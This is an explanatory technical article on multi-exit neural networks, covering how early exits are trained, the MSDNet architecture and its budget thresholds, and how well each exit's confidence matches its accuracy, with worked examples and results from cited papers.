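# Multi-exit neural networks and the uncertainty reported at each exit

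## What is a multi-exit network, and what does each exit report?

A multi-exit network, also known as an early-exit network, is a neural network that can give an answer before all of its layers have run. In an ordinary deep network, each layer transforms the output of the layer below, and a single head on the last layer turns the result into a prediction. A multi-exit network also has heads on some of the intermediate layers. The layers that the heads share form the backbone, and an exit is one head together with all the backbone layers that must run before it. A single pass through the network therefore produces a series of predictions, from an early one that needs little computation but is often rough to a final one that needs the whole network. The design suits settings where computation is limited or the amount available varies, such as phones, vehicles and services that process very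 large numbers of images.

Each exit also gives its prediction a score, called the confidence. This score can determine whether the network continues computing, and a person can use it to decide whether to rely on the prediction.

### A sequence of predictors on one backbone

In *Towards Anytime Classification in Early-Exit Architectures by Enforcing Conditional Monotonicity*, Jazbec, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe a network with M exits as M models. Model m gives a probability pₘ(y | x) to every possible label y of an input x. Each model has its own head parameters φₘ, and its backbone parameters θₘ include those of all earlier models (θ₁ ⊂ θ₂ ⊂ … ⊂ θ_M). Moving from the second exit to the third therefore requires only the layers between them and one more head, whereas separate networks of growing size would each have to start from the raw input.

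Most heads have only one or two layers, according to the survey *Why should we add early exits to neural networks?* (Scardapane, Scarpiniti and colleagues, 2020). Early layers of image networks produce very large outputs, so designers usually average these over the image before they reach the head. A simple way to place the heads is at fixed percentages of the network's total computation. Searching for the best placement is feasible only in small networks, because the number of possible placements grows exponentially with depth.

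The usual way to train such a network is to fit all exits at once, by minimising a weighted sum of their losses:

L = − Σₙ Σₘ wₘ log pₘ(yₙ | xₙ)

The first sum runs over the training examples, the second over the exits, and wₘ is the weight of exit m. An exit that gives the true label a probability of 0.99 adds about 0.01 times its weight to the total, and one that gives it 0.5 adds about 0.69 times its weight. Each exit's error signal flows back through all the layers beneath its head, so the lowest layers are trained for all the exits at once.

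Papers differ in how they weight the exits. Equal weights are the most common choice, and Huang, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Scale Dense Networks for Resource Efficient Image Classification*, found that they work well. Teerapittayanon, McDanel and Kung (2017), in *BranchyNet*, observed that giving the early exits more weight made the later ones more accurate, which they attributed to regularisation. *UniExit* (2026), which describes a system for running multi-exit networks on small devices, instead gives deeper exits more weight so that the shallow heads do not dominate the shared backbone. The networks and aims differed across these papers, so their results do not establish a general rule.

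Some theory helps explain why early exits do well under joint training. Püttschneider, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Optimal Control Foundation of Early Exits*, studied ResNets, networks in which each block adds a correction to its own input. They gave the final loss a weight of 1 and each intermediate loss a weight γ of at most 1. If, as they assume, the achievable training loss falls exponentially with depth, the total loss of a well-trained network stays below a constant J, however many blocks it has. Every exit with a loss above some level ε adds at least γε to that total, so at most J/(γε) exits can have a loss that high. With J = 3 and γ = 1, for example, at most six exits can have a training loss above 0.5, whether the network has 20 blocks or 200. The bound applies only to the training data and doesn't guarantee low loss on new inputs.

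Instead of training all the exits jointly, a developer can train one exit at a time, freezing the layers beneath it before moving up, or can take a finished network and train only new heads on its frozen backbone. Valade (2024), in *Accelerating Large Language Model Inference with Dynamic Self-Speculative Decoding*, used the second method with Pythia, a family of open language models. He added four heads to each model and trained them to match the full model's output instead of the true next word. Training only the heads leaves the final prediction unchanged, but the backbone can't adapt to make the early heads more accurate.

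### Origins

Intermediate classifiers were used to train networks before they were used for early exits. In *Deeply-Supervised Nets*, Lee, Xie and colleagues (2014) attached a classifier with a "companion objective" to each hidden layer to give the lower layers a direct training signal. Making networks deeper was then an open problem, as the same group recalled in *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), partly because error signals vanished or exploded as they passed down through the layers. The companion losses dropped out of training once they were small enough, and the final layer gave the answer.

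BranchyNet kept its extra heads in use after training. On LeNet, a small network for reading handwritten digits, one added exit handled 94% of the test images. The average time per image on a CPU fell from 3.37 to 0.62 milliseconds, with no loss of accuracy. On a 110-layer ResNet that classified small photographs, the time fell by nearly half, and accuracy dropped from 80.7% to 79.2%. Huang and colleagues later built the multi-scale dense network (MSDNet), a convolutional network designed for early exits from the start.

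### What a head outputs

A classifier head computes one raw score, or logit, for each class. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials. The probabilities are positive and add up to one, and the class with the largest probability is the prediction. In a language model, the classes are the tokens of the vocabulary, which are words and word fragments, and each head assigns every token a probability of coming next.

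A regressor head predicts a quantity, such as a distance or a price. The simplest kind outputs a single number, with no indication of how far off it may be. A more informative head outputs a mean and a variance, which describe a bell curve over the possible values. The variance then indicates the head's uncertainty, as the spread of probabilities does in a classifier.

### Three ways to use the exits

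In the first use, the developer sets an exit threshold τ, and computation stops at the first exit whose confidence exceeds τ. Easy inputs stop at early exits, while hard ones continue to later exits. If an input reaches the last exit, the network uses that exit's prediction regardless of its confidence. Raising τ generally increases both accuracy and computation. The amount of computation needed for any single input is unknown in advance.

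In anytime prediction, an outside event, such as a deadline in a moving car, ends the computation at a moment that neither the user nor the developer chose, and the network returns its most recent prediction. Huang and colleagues treat the computational budget as random and minimize the expected loss over the budgets that may occur. Confidence does not affect when the computation ends, but it matters to whoever receives a prediction from an unfinished pass.

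Budgeted batch classification fixes the total computation for a set of inputs, but the network can divide it unevenly among them. Each exit again has a stopping threshold, which the developer now derives from the budget. Huang and colleagues assume that the same fraction q of the inputs reaching any exit will leave there. Suppose reaching each of three exits takes 1, 2 and 4 units of computation, counted from the input, and q is one half. After scaling so that the shares add up to one, four sevenths of the inputs leave at the first exit, two sevenths at the second and one seventh at the third. The average is 12/7, or about 1.7 units per input, against 4 for running every input to the end. A larger budget allows a smaller q, which sends more inputs to later exits. The developer then picks the thresholds on held-out images so that roughly the intended share of inputs leaves at each exit.

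"Early exit" can also mean stopping a reasoning model's written chain of thought early, which shortens the text rather than skipping layers.

### Three scores for confidence

Three scores are common, and all are computed from the same list of probabilities. For example, an exit might give three classes the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

- The largest probability is 0.7. MSDNet uses this score.
- The gap between the top two is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (2022), an early-exit method for text generation, includes it among its scores.
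- The entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.80. Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread, from 0 when one class has all of it to ln 3 ≈ 1.10 when three classes have equal shares. Low entropy means high confidence, so BranchyNet stops when the entropy falls below its threshold.

The scores can rank two inputs differently by confidence. If the probabilities are 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15, the largest is the same as in the output above. The gap is larger, at 0.55, which suggests more confidence, but the entropy is also higher, at 0.82, which suggests less. With only two classes, the three scores always give the same ranking because each depends only on the larger probability. With a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, the rankings can differ in many ways.

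Valade compared the three scores on six Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. He counted an exit's prediction as right if it matched the token that the full model would have chosen, whether or not that token was the true one. For each score, he measured how well a threshold could separate the exits' right predictions from their wrong ones, and entropy did best on every model.

Other methods train a separate part of the network to produce the score. BERxiT, a system covered in *A Survey of Early Exit Deep Neural Networks in NLP* (2025), has a small "learning-to-exit" module that estimates how uncertain the network is about an input.

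### Calibration and the scores that measure it

The softmax function does not guarantee that a prediction with a confidence of 0.9 has a 90% chance of being correct. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) call a classifier perfectly calibrated if, for every value of p, a share p of the predictions it makes with confidence p is correct. Of 100 predictions made with 80% confidence, for example, 80 should be correct. Multi-exit networks have the same problem at every exit. In *SQUAD*, Gambella, Pittorino and colleagues (2026) say that confidence thresholds are often unreliable because of poor calibration, and they replace the single exit's score with a vote among several networks.

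The standard measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the predictions into groups of similar confidence, takes the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the sizes of these differences:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / n) · |accₖ − confₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of predictions in group k and n is the total number of predictions. Suppose an exit answers 100 yes-or-no questions, each with 90% confidence, and gets 80 right. All the answers fall into one group, so the ECE is |0.80 − 0.90| = 0.10.

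The ECE doesn't show whether an exit is overconfident or underconfident, so *ADC-RANet* (2026) reports a signed version for each exit, mean confidence minus accuracy. In the example this is +0.10, so the exit is overconfident. The sign matters for a network that stops itself, because overconfidence makes it stop too soon on wrong answers and underconfidence makes it run unnecessary layers.

Two other measures score each prediction separately. Log loss, which training minimises, is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true answer. In the example, the 80 right answers score −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.105 each and the 20 wrong ones −ln 0.1 ≈ 2.303 each, for an average of 0.545. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. (With more than two classes, the usual form adds up the squared differences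 over all classes.) The right answers score 0.01 each and the wrong ones 0.81, for an average of 0.170. Lower is better for both measures, and both are lowest, on average, when the stated probabilities are the true ones.

The table sets this exit beside two others that also get 80 of the 100 questions right.

| Confidence given | Right answers | ECE | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
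| 90% on all 100 | 80 | 0.10 | 0.545 | 0.170 |
| 80% on all 100 | 80 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.160 |
| 98% on 50, 62% on the other 50 | 49 and 31 | 0 | 0.381 | 0.128 |

The exits in the lower two rows are both perfectly calibrated, but the one in the last row is much more useful. The other exit reports 80% confidence for every input, which matches its accuracy, but any threshold would stop either every input or none. The exit in the last row reports higher confidence for answers that are more likely to be correct, so a threshold of 90% would stop the first fifty inputs and send the rest deeper into the network. The ECE does not reflect this difference, but log loss and the Brier score do.

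### Noise and ignorance

An exit's prediction can be uncertain for more than one reason. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the task itself, as when a photograph is so blurred that careful people disagree about which animal it shows. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited knowledge, and more training data or a better model would reduce it.

The division is exact for log loss. Kubaty, Szatkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks*, split an exit's expected log loss on an input into the irreducible uncertainty of the label and an excess due to the exit's prediction. Suppose 70% of images just like the blurred one show a cat and 30% show a lynx. The irreducible part is the entropy of that split, 0.611. An exit that gives each animal 50% has an expected loss of 0.693, and so an excess of 0.082. A deeper exit that gives 70% and 30% has no excess, and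 no exit can have an expected loss below 0.611. Unlike in a single-exit network, the excess at a shallow exit includes uncertainty that remains only because the later layers have not yet run.

Class probabilities do not separate the two kinds of uncertainty. An output of 50% and 50% may reflect a real coin toss or an input unlike anything in the training data. Some regressor heads do separate them. *Early-Exit Neural Networks with Nested Prediction Sets* (Jazbec, Forré and colleagues, 2023) keeps the backbone fixed and treats the weights of each head as uncertain, since the training data only partly determine them. The variance at each exit is then the sum of two terms, one for noise in the observations and one for the remaining uncertainty about the weights. If a head predicts a temperature of 20 degrees with a noise variance of 4 and a weight variance of 5, the total variance is 9 and the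 standard deviation is 3 degrees. More training data would reduce the weight variance but not the noise variance.

An exit can also express its uncertainty as a prediction set, which is a set of labels or an interval of values meant to contain the truth with a stated probability. The set's coverage is the share of cases in which it actually contains the truth. For the temperature above, a 95% interval would run from about 14 to 26 degrees.

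### Two jobs for one number

A user can judge how far to trust an exit's answer from its confidence, which should therefore match the chance that the answer is right. The confidence can also be used to determine when the network stops, but for that purpose it should instead indicate whether the remaining layers are likely to improve the answer.

Valade sets the exit thresholds so that a chosen share of the predictions above them, say 95%, agree with the full model. This lets the network skip layers with little change to its usual output, but the 95% is not the chance that a token is correct. If the full model is right about 60% of the time, a user who read the 95% that way would be badly misled.

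Kubaty and colleagues describe a case in which the two jobs require opposite scores. They consider a "futile" input, one that no exit in the network can classify correctly. A calibrated exit tends to give such an input low confidence, which is what a user should see. But the low confidence also keeps the input below the threshold at each exit, so the network runs all its layers and still returns a wrong answer. The network would need a high score to stop at the first exit, where the answer is just as wrong but takes much less computation.

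## How does the multi-scale dense network make early exits accurate without harming late ones?

Early heads added to an ordinary convolutional network are inaccurate, and they also reduce the accuracy of the final head. The multi-scale dense network (MSDNet), which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2017, addresses both problems through the design of its backbone. Newer networks are more accurate for the same computation, but MSDNet remains a common baseline, and much of the later work changes its layout or training.

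### Two problems with early heads

A convolutional network slides small filters across an image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that shows where a particular pattern occurs. The early layers of an ordinary network work at a fine scale, with large grids and small patterns such as edges. Later layers shrink the grids, so each cell covers more of the image. A label such as "horse" applies to the whole image, so a head needs coarse features, which the early layers lack.

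The other problem, interference, arises in training. A middle layer has to pass on details that become useful only several layers later, but a head on that layer pushes it towards features that are useful immediately.

Huang and colleagues measured both effects on CIFAR-100, a set of 60,000 small photographs in 100 classes. They used a ResNet and a DenseNet, in which each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block. They added one extra head to each network at one of six evenly spaced positions and gave it the same loss weight as the final head. In the ResNet, the extra head's accuracy rose in steps as it was placed deeper, with the big jumps right after the layers that shrink the feature maps. This pattern would be expected if a lack of coarse features makes early heads less accurate.

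The extra head also reduced the accuracy of the ResNet's final head by up to 7%, and the reduction was greater when the extra head was closer to the input. The DenseNet's final head lost much less, wherever the extra head was. Huang and colleagues suggest that an early head makes the layers beneath it discard information that the later layers need. In a DenseNet, the later layers can still get that information directly from layers that came before it was discarded. The difference between the two networks fits this explanation, though the experiment did not measure the discarded information.

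### A grid of depth and scale

MSDNet arranges its feature maps in a grid, with one column for each layer and one row for each scale. The version for CIFAR-100 has three scales, with maps of 32×32, 16×16 and 8×8 cells. The first layer computes fine maps from the image, then shrinks them step by step to fill the rest of its column. Coarse features therefore exist from the first layer onwards, and fine ones remain available to later layers.

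From the second layer on, two operations produce the maps at each position of the grid. A regular convolution h takes all earlier maps of the same scale and keeps their resolution. A strided convolution g takes all earlier maps of the next finer scale and moves its filter two cells at a time, which halves the resolution. The network then places the two outputs side by side. If x(ℓ, s) stands for the maps at layer ℓ and scale s, with scale 1 the finest, then

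x(ℓ, s) = [ h( x(1, s), …, x(ℓ−1, s) ), g( x(1, s−1), …, x(ℓ−1, s−1) ) ]

The finest scale has no finer neighbour, so it uses only h. The long lists of inputs are the dense connections, which MSDNet takes from DenseNet. They let a later layer bypass features that training has tailored to an early head.

Each head uses only the coarsest-scale maps, taken from all layers so far. In the CIFAR version, a head begins with two convolutions of 128 filters each, which reduce the 8×8 grid to 4×4 and then to 2×2. Average pooling turns each 2×2 grid into a single number, and a linear layer converts the resulting 128 numbers into 100 logits. All heads have a loss weight of 1, but a designer who knows how often each computational budget will occur could choose the weights to match.

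Keeping every scale to the end would waste computation, so the network drops the finest remaining scale after each third of its depth. It also uses "lazy evaluation", which postpones computing any map the next head does not need until the image continues past that head. With three scales, a head at layer 10 needs the coarse maps up to layer 10, the middle ones up to layer 9 and the fine ones only up to layer 8.

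Huang and colleagues tested which parts of the design matter by removing them one at a time from a network with six early heads, while keeping total computation at about 300 million operations. Removing the dense connections sharply reduced accuracy at every exit, while removing the multiple scales reduced it only at the early exits. Removing the early heads as well left a plain convolutional network, which uses a fixed amount of computation. At that amount, it roughly matched MSDNet and was clearly more accurate than the multi-exit network without dense connections, which suggests that dense connections matter most when a network has several heads.

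### From a budget to thresholds

In budgeted batch classification, the same fraction q of the images reaching any exit leaves there. Huang and colleagues therefore give exit k this share of all images:

q_k = z(1 − q)^(k−1) q

The factor (1 − q)^(k−1) is the fraction of images that did not stop at an earlier exit, and the constant z makes the shares add up to one. For q = 0.5 and three exits, the unscaled shares add up to 7/8, so z is 8/7 and the final shares are again 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. If classifying an image at these exits takes 1, 2 and 3 units of computation, the average is 4/7 + 4/7 + 3/7 = 11/7, or about 1.57 units per image.

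In practice, the developer knows the compute budget B, the number of images M and the computation C_k needed to run the network up to each exit, and looks for a q that satisfies M · Σₖ q_k C_k ≤ B. For example, a budget of 1,100 units for 700 images gives q = 0.5.

The thresholds then come from held-out images. With 700 of them, the threshold at the first exit is the 400th highest confidence at that exit. The threshold at the second exit is the 200th highest confidence there among the remaining 300 images, and the last 100 go to the final exit. This procedure uses confidence only to rank images at the same exit, so it can meet the budget even if the confidences are badly calibrated. However, it meets the budget only on average, and a batch of unusually hard images will take more computation.

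The rule also puts an upper limit on average computation. As q approaches zero, the three shares become equal and the average approaches 2 units, so a developer with 2.5 units available cannot use them all. *Learning to Weight Samples for Dynamic Early-exiting Networks* (Han, Pu and colleagues, 2022) uses a form without this limit, in which each exit's share is r times the previous one. Setting r to 0.5 gives the same shares as before, while 2 reverses them to 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7, for an average of about 2.43 units.

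Neither version accounts for how accurate the exits are. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Not All Images are Worth 16x16 Words*, instead search directly for the thresholds that give the highest accuracy within the budget. They use a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines the best candidates found so far.

### The original results

The main test was ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Huang and colleagues trained three MSDNets of different depths and, for each computation budget, used the one that did best on held-out images. With an average of 1.7 billion operations per image, MSDNet classified about 75% of the test images correctly, about 6 percentage points more than a ResNet using the same amount of computation. DenseNets needed two to three times as many operations to reach the same accuracy. On CIFAR-100, MSDNet matched the accuracy of a 110-layer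 ResNet while using a tenth of the computation.

For anytime prediction, the baseline was a series of separate networks, run from smallest to largest with their predictions averaged. On ImageNet, MSDNet was about 4 to 8 percentage points more accurate for budgets between 1 and 3 billion operations. On CIFAR-100, the separate networks matched MSDNet at the smallest budgets, because the first network has no later exits to support. They fell behind once a second network had to run, because it processed the image from scratch.

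These accuracies are averages over many images, and the prediction for a single image can get worse with depth. Jazbec and colleagues found that MSDNet classifies about 30% of CIFAR-100 test images correctly at one exit and incorrectly at a later one.

When Wang and colleagues tested MSDNet on ImageNet with their own way of setting thresholds, it reached 74.2% accuracy at 2 billion operations, slightly lower than in the original paper. The resolution adaptive network (RANet), a successor that computes high-resolution features only for images whose predictions remain uncertain, reached 75.1%.

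### Changing the training of MSDNet

Dense connections keep the early heads from harming the final one, but late heads can also harm early ones. In *Improved Techniques for Training Adaptive Deep Networks*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2019) kept MSDNet's backbone and made three changes, known together as IMTA.

One of them, gradient equilibrium, rescales gradients, the error signals that training sends back through the layers. With equal loss weights, the lowest of three blocks receives gradients from three exits and the highest from only one. The sum in the low blocks can vary widely between batches, which makes training unstable. Li and colleagues rescale the gradients on their way down so that each block receives their average instead of their sum. This multiplies each exit's gradient by 1/3 in the lowest block, 1/2 in the middle one and 1 in the highest. Loss weights can't do this because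 each one scales an exit's gradient by the same amount in every block.

The other two changes pass information between the heads. Each head receives the previous head's logits, so it only has to correct them, and no gradient flows back along this path to interfere with the earlier head's training. The early heads are also trained by distillation, which means they learn from the final head's probabilities as well as the true labels.

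On a five-exit MSDNet for CIFAR-100, the three changes together raised accuracy from 60.1% to 60.8% at the first exit and from 71.8% to 73.5% at the last. Passing the logits forward alone raised accuracy at the last exit to 73.3%. It also made the first two exits' rankings of images by confidence more similar.

IMTA still trains every exit on every image, although in use the easy images never reach the late exits. Han and colleagues addressed this mismatch with a small weighting network that gives each training image a separate weight at each exit. Their method, L2W-DEN, divides every training batch into two halves and proceeds as follows:

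1. It makes a trial update of MSDNet, using the weighted losses on one half.
2. It simulates early exits on the other half. Each exit takes its share of the images, choosing those on which it is most confident among the ones still left.
3. It adjusts the weighting network to lower each exit's loss on the images that the exit took.
4. It makes the real update of MSDNet with the new weights.

The weighting network is used only during training, so it adds no computation at inference. In a seven-exit MSDNet on CIFAR-100, the method raised accuracy from 61.1% to 62.5% at the first exit and from 64.6% to 66.3% at the second. These figures cover the whole test set, including images that would normally leave at a different exit. On ImageNet, the weighted network reached 75.4% accuracy in 70% of the time the original MSDNet took.

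It is less clear why the method works. When Han and colleagues plotted the weights for the first and third exits of an ImageNet model, the weights were higher for images with a low loss at both exits. They had expected early exits to emphasise easy images and late exits to emphasise hard ones. Training each exit only on the images it would handle reduced accuracy sharply, so every exit seems to benefit from training on the full range of images.

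*Balancing Accuracy and Efficiency in Budget-Aware Early-Exiting Neural Networks*, by Addad, Lechervy and Jurie, describes a similar problem. Their method estimates the chance that an image will leave at each exit. If an image has a 60% chance of stopping at the first of three exits and a 50% chance of stopping at the second if it gets there, the three probabilities are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. When the loss weights depended only on these probabilities and the computation each exit requires, training tended to favour a single exit. Adding a constant weight of 1 for every image at every exit corrected this.

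### Later designs for images

Some later networks keep the grid and change its connections. In MSDNet, a coarse map can use finer maps only from earlier layers. Addad, Lechervy and Jurie, in *Multi-Exit Resource-Efficient Neural Architecture for Image Classification with Optimized Fusion Block*, also let a coarse map use the finer map from its own layer, and they made the first layers cheaper to compute. On CIFAR-100, their network's last exit reached 76.3% accuracy, against 74.3% for MSDNet's, and used 15% fewer operations. They also trained with stronger data augmentation than the original MSDNet did, including blending pairs of images, so the new connections may not account for the whole gain.

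Techniques developed for MSDNet do not always work on its successors. *ADC-RANet* tests one that reserves some features for a single exit, so that only that exit's loss can change them. In RANet, this technique improved the first two exits and made all the later ones worse. The paper attributes this to the order in which each network builds its fine and coarse features. In MSDNet, all the losses can still change the fine features, and later coarse features can draw on them. RANet builds its fine features on the coarse ones from earlier exits, and the later exits' losses can no longer adapt the reserved part of those coarse features.

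Vision transformers divide an image into patches and compare every patch with every other one, so the computation they need rises steeply with the number of patches. They can also have heads on intermediate layers, but when Wang and colleagues added two to T2T-ViT-14, its ImageNet accuracy levelled off at about 79.5%, compared with 81.5% without them.

The Dynamic Vision Transformer varies the number of patches instead of the number of layers. It runs up to three transformers in turn, splitting the image into 7×7, 10×10 and 14×14 patches, and stops once the confidence is high enough. Each later transformer reuses the features and attention patterns of the one before it. This reuse raised accuracy at the last exit from 76.7% to 80.0%, with 11% more computation. Accuracy at the first exit fell from 70.3% to 69.0%, because the first transformer now also had to produce useful features for the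 others. At an average of 1.5 billion operations, the full system reached 78.9%, compared with 74.6% for RANet and 73.7% for MSDNet.

Wang and colleagues also measured how much the confidence score contributes. When images stopped at random, in the same proportions at each exit, accuracy at 1.5 billion operations was 73.6%, more than 5 points lower than when the largest probability decided where they stopped. Using entropy instead gave 78.4%, slightly less than using the largest probability. Valade found that entropy did better in language models, so the better score may depend on the task.

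Han, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic Perceiver for Efficient Visual Recognition*, gave the early heads a separate branch. One branch extracts image features in the usual way. The other starts from a set of learned vectors and gathers information from the features at each of four stages. The two branches exchange information throughout. The early heads use only the second branch, so the image features do not have to be suitable for immediate classification.

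The table gives ImageNet accuracy with and without one early head. RegNet is an ordinary convolutional network and T2T-ViT-7 is a small vision transformer.

| Network | Final head, no early head | Final head, with early head | Early head |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegNet | 77.0% | 75.8% | 72.4% |
| T2T-ViT-7 | 71.7% | 69.5% | 65.4% |
| Dynamic Perceiver, head on the feature branch | 77.1% | 76.9% | 75.6% |
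| Dynamic Perceiver, head on the classification branch | 77.1% | 77.8% | 76.8% |

In the last row, the early head made the final one more accurate. Han and colleagues suspect that the early head's loss gives the classification branch a useful extra training signal, as in deeply supervised networks. But they put heads only after the last two stages, because heads at the first two brought little benefit. The design therefore avoids interference but does not make very early exits accurate.

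### Training the heads with the backbone or after it

Another way to protect the final head is to train only the early heads on a frozen backbone, as Valade did. *A Comparative Study of CNN Optimization Methods for Edge AI* (2026) uses this approach to prevent interference between exits and keep the original features stable.

*How to Train Your Multi-Exit Model?* (Kubaty, Wójcik and colleagues, 2024; presented at a conference in 2025) compares this approach with joint training and with a mixed method that first trains the backbone with only the final head, then trains everything together. The table shows test accuracy when the average computation per image is at most a given percentage of the computation the full backbone uses.

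| Network and data | Training | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSDNet, CIFAR-100 | Frozen backbone | 56.7 | 64.0 | 68.6 | 70.4 |
| | Joint | 65.9 | 72.0 | 74.7 | 75.9 |
| | Mixed | 65.9 | 72.0 | 75.5 | 76.5 |
| ResNet-50, TinyImageNet | Frozen backbone | 38.5 | 49.3 | 60.5 | 65.7 |
| | Joint | 53.0 | 62.2 | 65.1 | 65.0 |
| | Mixed | 52.9 | 63.3 | 67.2 | 67.2 |
| Vision transformer (ViT-S), ImageNet | Frozen backbone | 10.2 | 33.9 | 68.0 | 78.4 |
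| | Joint | 50.1 | 74.0 | 76.4 | 76.4 |
| | Mixed | 49.5 | 75.2 | 78.3 | 78.3 |

Freezing the backbone greatly reduces accuracy at small budgets, especially in the transformer. Joint training does well at small budgets but lowers the transformer's accuracy by 2 points at the full budget. The mixed method comes close to the best result in every column. Unusually, joint training in MSDNet beats the frozen backbone by more than 5 points even at the full budget. MSDNet's early heads appear to help the final one, much as they do in Dynamic Perceiver.

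The mixed method has less of an advantage when the backbone has already had extensive training. Kubaty and colleagues adapted ViT-B, a larger vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet, to CIFAR-100. At the full computational budget, accuracy was 90.0% with the frozen backbone, 88.2% with the mixed method and 87.9% with joint training. At 35% of that budget, the frozen backbone reached only 28.5%, while the other two exceeded 73%. A frozen backbone is a reasonable choice if most inputs will run through the whole network, or if other applications share the same backbone. It also trains fastest, needing about 520 passes through the training data on ResNet-50, compared with 1,170 for the mixed method and 1,610 for joint training.

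Researchers disagree about which exits have the most influence on a jointly trained backbone. *Confidence-gated training for efficient early-exit neural networks* (2025) warns that the deeper heads may dominate the shared layers, and proposes loss weights that vary with the input. Kubaty and colleagues compared the direction of each head's gradient with that of the total gradient in a ResNet-50. The middle heads had the most influence in joint training, and the last head in mixed training. *ADC-RANet* found that RANet's first exit had the largest gradient, and that changing the loss weights only moved the conflict elsewhere. Which exits have the most influence therefore seems to depend on the architecture and the training method.

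This also affects which remedies are worth using. With joint training, gradient equilibrium raised the ResNet-50's accuracy by 0.7 points at the full budget. With mixed training, it made almost no difference at the full budget and lowered accuracy by 1.2 points at a quarter of the budget.

The best size for a head also depends on the training method. A larger head can be more accurate, but *ERDE* (2025) points out that its computation is wasted whenever the confidence is too low to stop. Kubaty and colleagues tested heads with a second layer on a small vision transformer. With a frozen backbone, the extra layer raised accuracy from 26.4% to as much as 34.0% at a quarter of the full computation. With mixed training, the gain at that level was less than 1 percentage point, and the larger heads slightly reduced accuracy at higher levels of computation. A simple head may be enough when the backbone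 can adapt to its heads.

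## Do the confidences of image exits match their accuracy, and what repairs them?

MSDNet's budget thresholds work even when its confidences are badly calibrated. But confidences need to match accuracy when a person reads them or a developer sets the same threshold at every exit. The confidences of image networks often don't match their accuracy.

### How far off untreated exits are

Meronen, Trapp and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing Overconfidence in Dynamic Neural Networks*, trained small, medium and large MSDNets on each of three image datasets. They averaged each network's ECE over a range of computational budgets. On CIFAR-100 the ECE was 0.182 for the small network, 0.190 for the medium and 0.178 for the large, so confidence and accuracy differed by about 18 percentage points on average. On ImageNet the figures were only 0.019, 0.033 and 0.050.

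Meronen and colleagues attribute the difference to overfitting. A network that already classifies its training images correctly can still lower its log loss by giving each correct label a probability closer to one. This also raises its confidence on new images, but not its accuracy. The CIFAR-100 networks were trained on 45,000 images, while the ImageNet networks were trained on 1.23 million, which are much harder to fit this closely.

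Results on the third data set, Caltech-256, support this explanation. The networks trained on it had almost the same layout as the ImageNet ones but saw only 23,107 training images, and their ECE was between 0.16 and 0.18. The number of classes and the length of training also differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training set size.

*Performance Control in Early Exiting to Deploy Large Models* (Mofakhami, Bayat and colleagues, 2024) separately measured each exit of an eight-exit MSDNet on CIFAR-100.

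| Exit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.062 | 0.083 | 0.089 | 0.091 | 0.107 | 0.102 | 0.119 | 0.139 |

The later exits are more accurate, but their confidence grows faster than their accuracy. Errors at early exits can still be more harmful, because a confident wrong answer there ends the computation before the later exits run. Mofakhami and colleagues show this with a vision transformer that has a head on every layer. With a confidence threshold of 0.75, the network stops at layer 5 on a plain photograph of a snake and gives the wrong label.

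More recent networks can be badly calibrated on ImageNet too. Kubaty and colleagues report an ECE, averaged over the exits, of 0.16 for a small vision transformer and 0.18 for EfficientNet-B2, a convolutional network. Their MSDNet had an average ECE of 0.21 on CIFAR-100.

Overfitting may not be the cause here, because Kubaty and colleagues trained with blended images and labels, which can push confidence below accuracy. The ECE does not show whether confidence is too high or too low. Another of their networks, a ResNet-34 trained on photographs, had an ECE of 0.21 on new photographs but only 0.04 on clip art, where it was far less accurate. An overconfident network would normally have a higher ECE on clip art than on photographs, so this one was probably underconfident on photographs.

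### Why exits are harder to calibrate than a single classifier

An ordinary classifier answers every input, so a developer can calibrate it on a random sample. In an early-exit network, a later exit receives only the inputs that earlier exits did not answer, which are not a random sample.

Suppose, as an invented example, that exit 2 would give 90% confidence to 500 inputs and be right on 450 of them, which is perfect calibration. Exit 1 has already answered 400 of these inputs, mostly easy ones, and exit 2 would have been right on 380 of those. Only the other 100 reach exit 2, and it is right on 70 of them, so its 90% confidence is 20 points too high for the inputs it has to answer.

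The error arises because exit 1's low confidence carries information that exit 2's confidence does not include. An exit's own threshold causes no such error, because it depends only on that exit's confidence. If an exit correctly classifies 90% of the inputs to which it assigns 90% confidence, the same accuracy holds for those that leave there.

Anytime prediction avoids this selection effect if the deadline is independent of the input, so each exit should then be calibrated over all inputs. The same exit may therefore need different corrections depending on whether a deadline or a threshold ends the computation.

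In *CalexNet*, Aperstein and Apartsin (2025) measured how the inputs change from exit to exit. They added three exits to a frozen ResNet-18 and tested it on 10,000 CIFAR-100 images, with the 100 classes merged into 20. The table gives the results for one of their threshold settings.

| Exit | Images arriving | Share in the three most common classes | Images leaving | ECE among those leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
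| 1 | 10,000 | 15.0% | 3,711 | 0.102 |
| 2 | 6,289 | 21.5% | 2,297 | 0.146 |
| 3 | 3,992 | 24.4% | 3,344 | 0.210 |
| Final head | 648 | 31.5% | 648 | – |

The classes become less balanced with depth, and the ECE doubles between the first exit and the third. The selection effect would produce this pattern, but it cannot explain the ECE of 0.102 at exit 1, because that exit receives every image. The confidences in this network come from a separate head trained to predict agreement with the full network rather than correctness, which may contribute to the calibration error at every exit.

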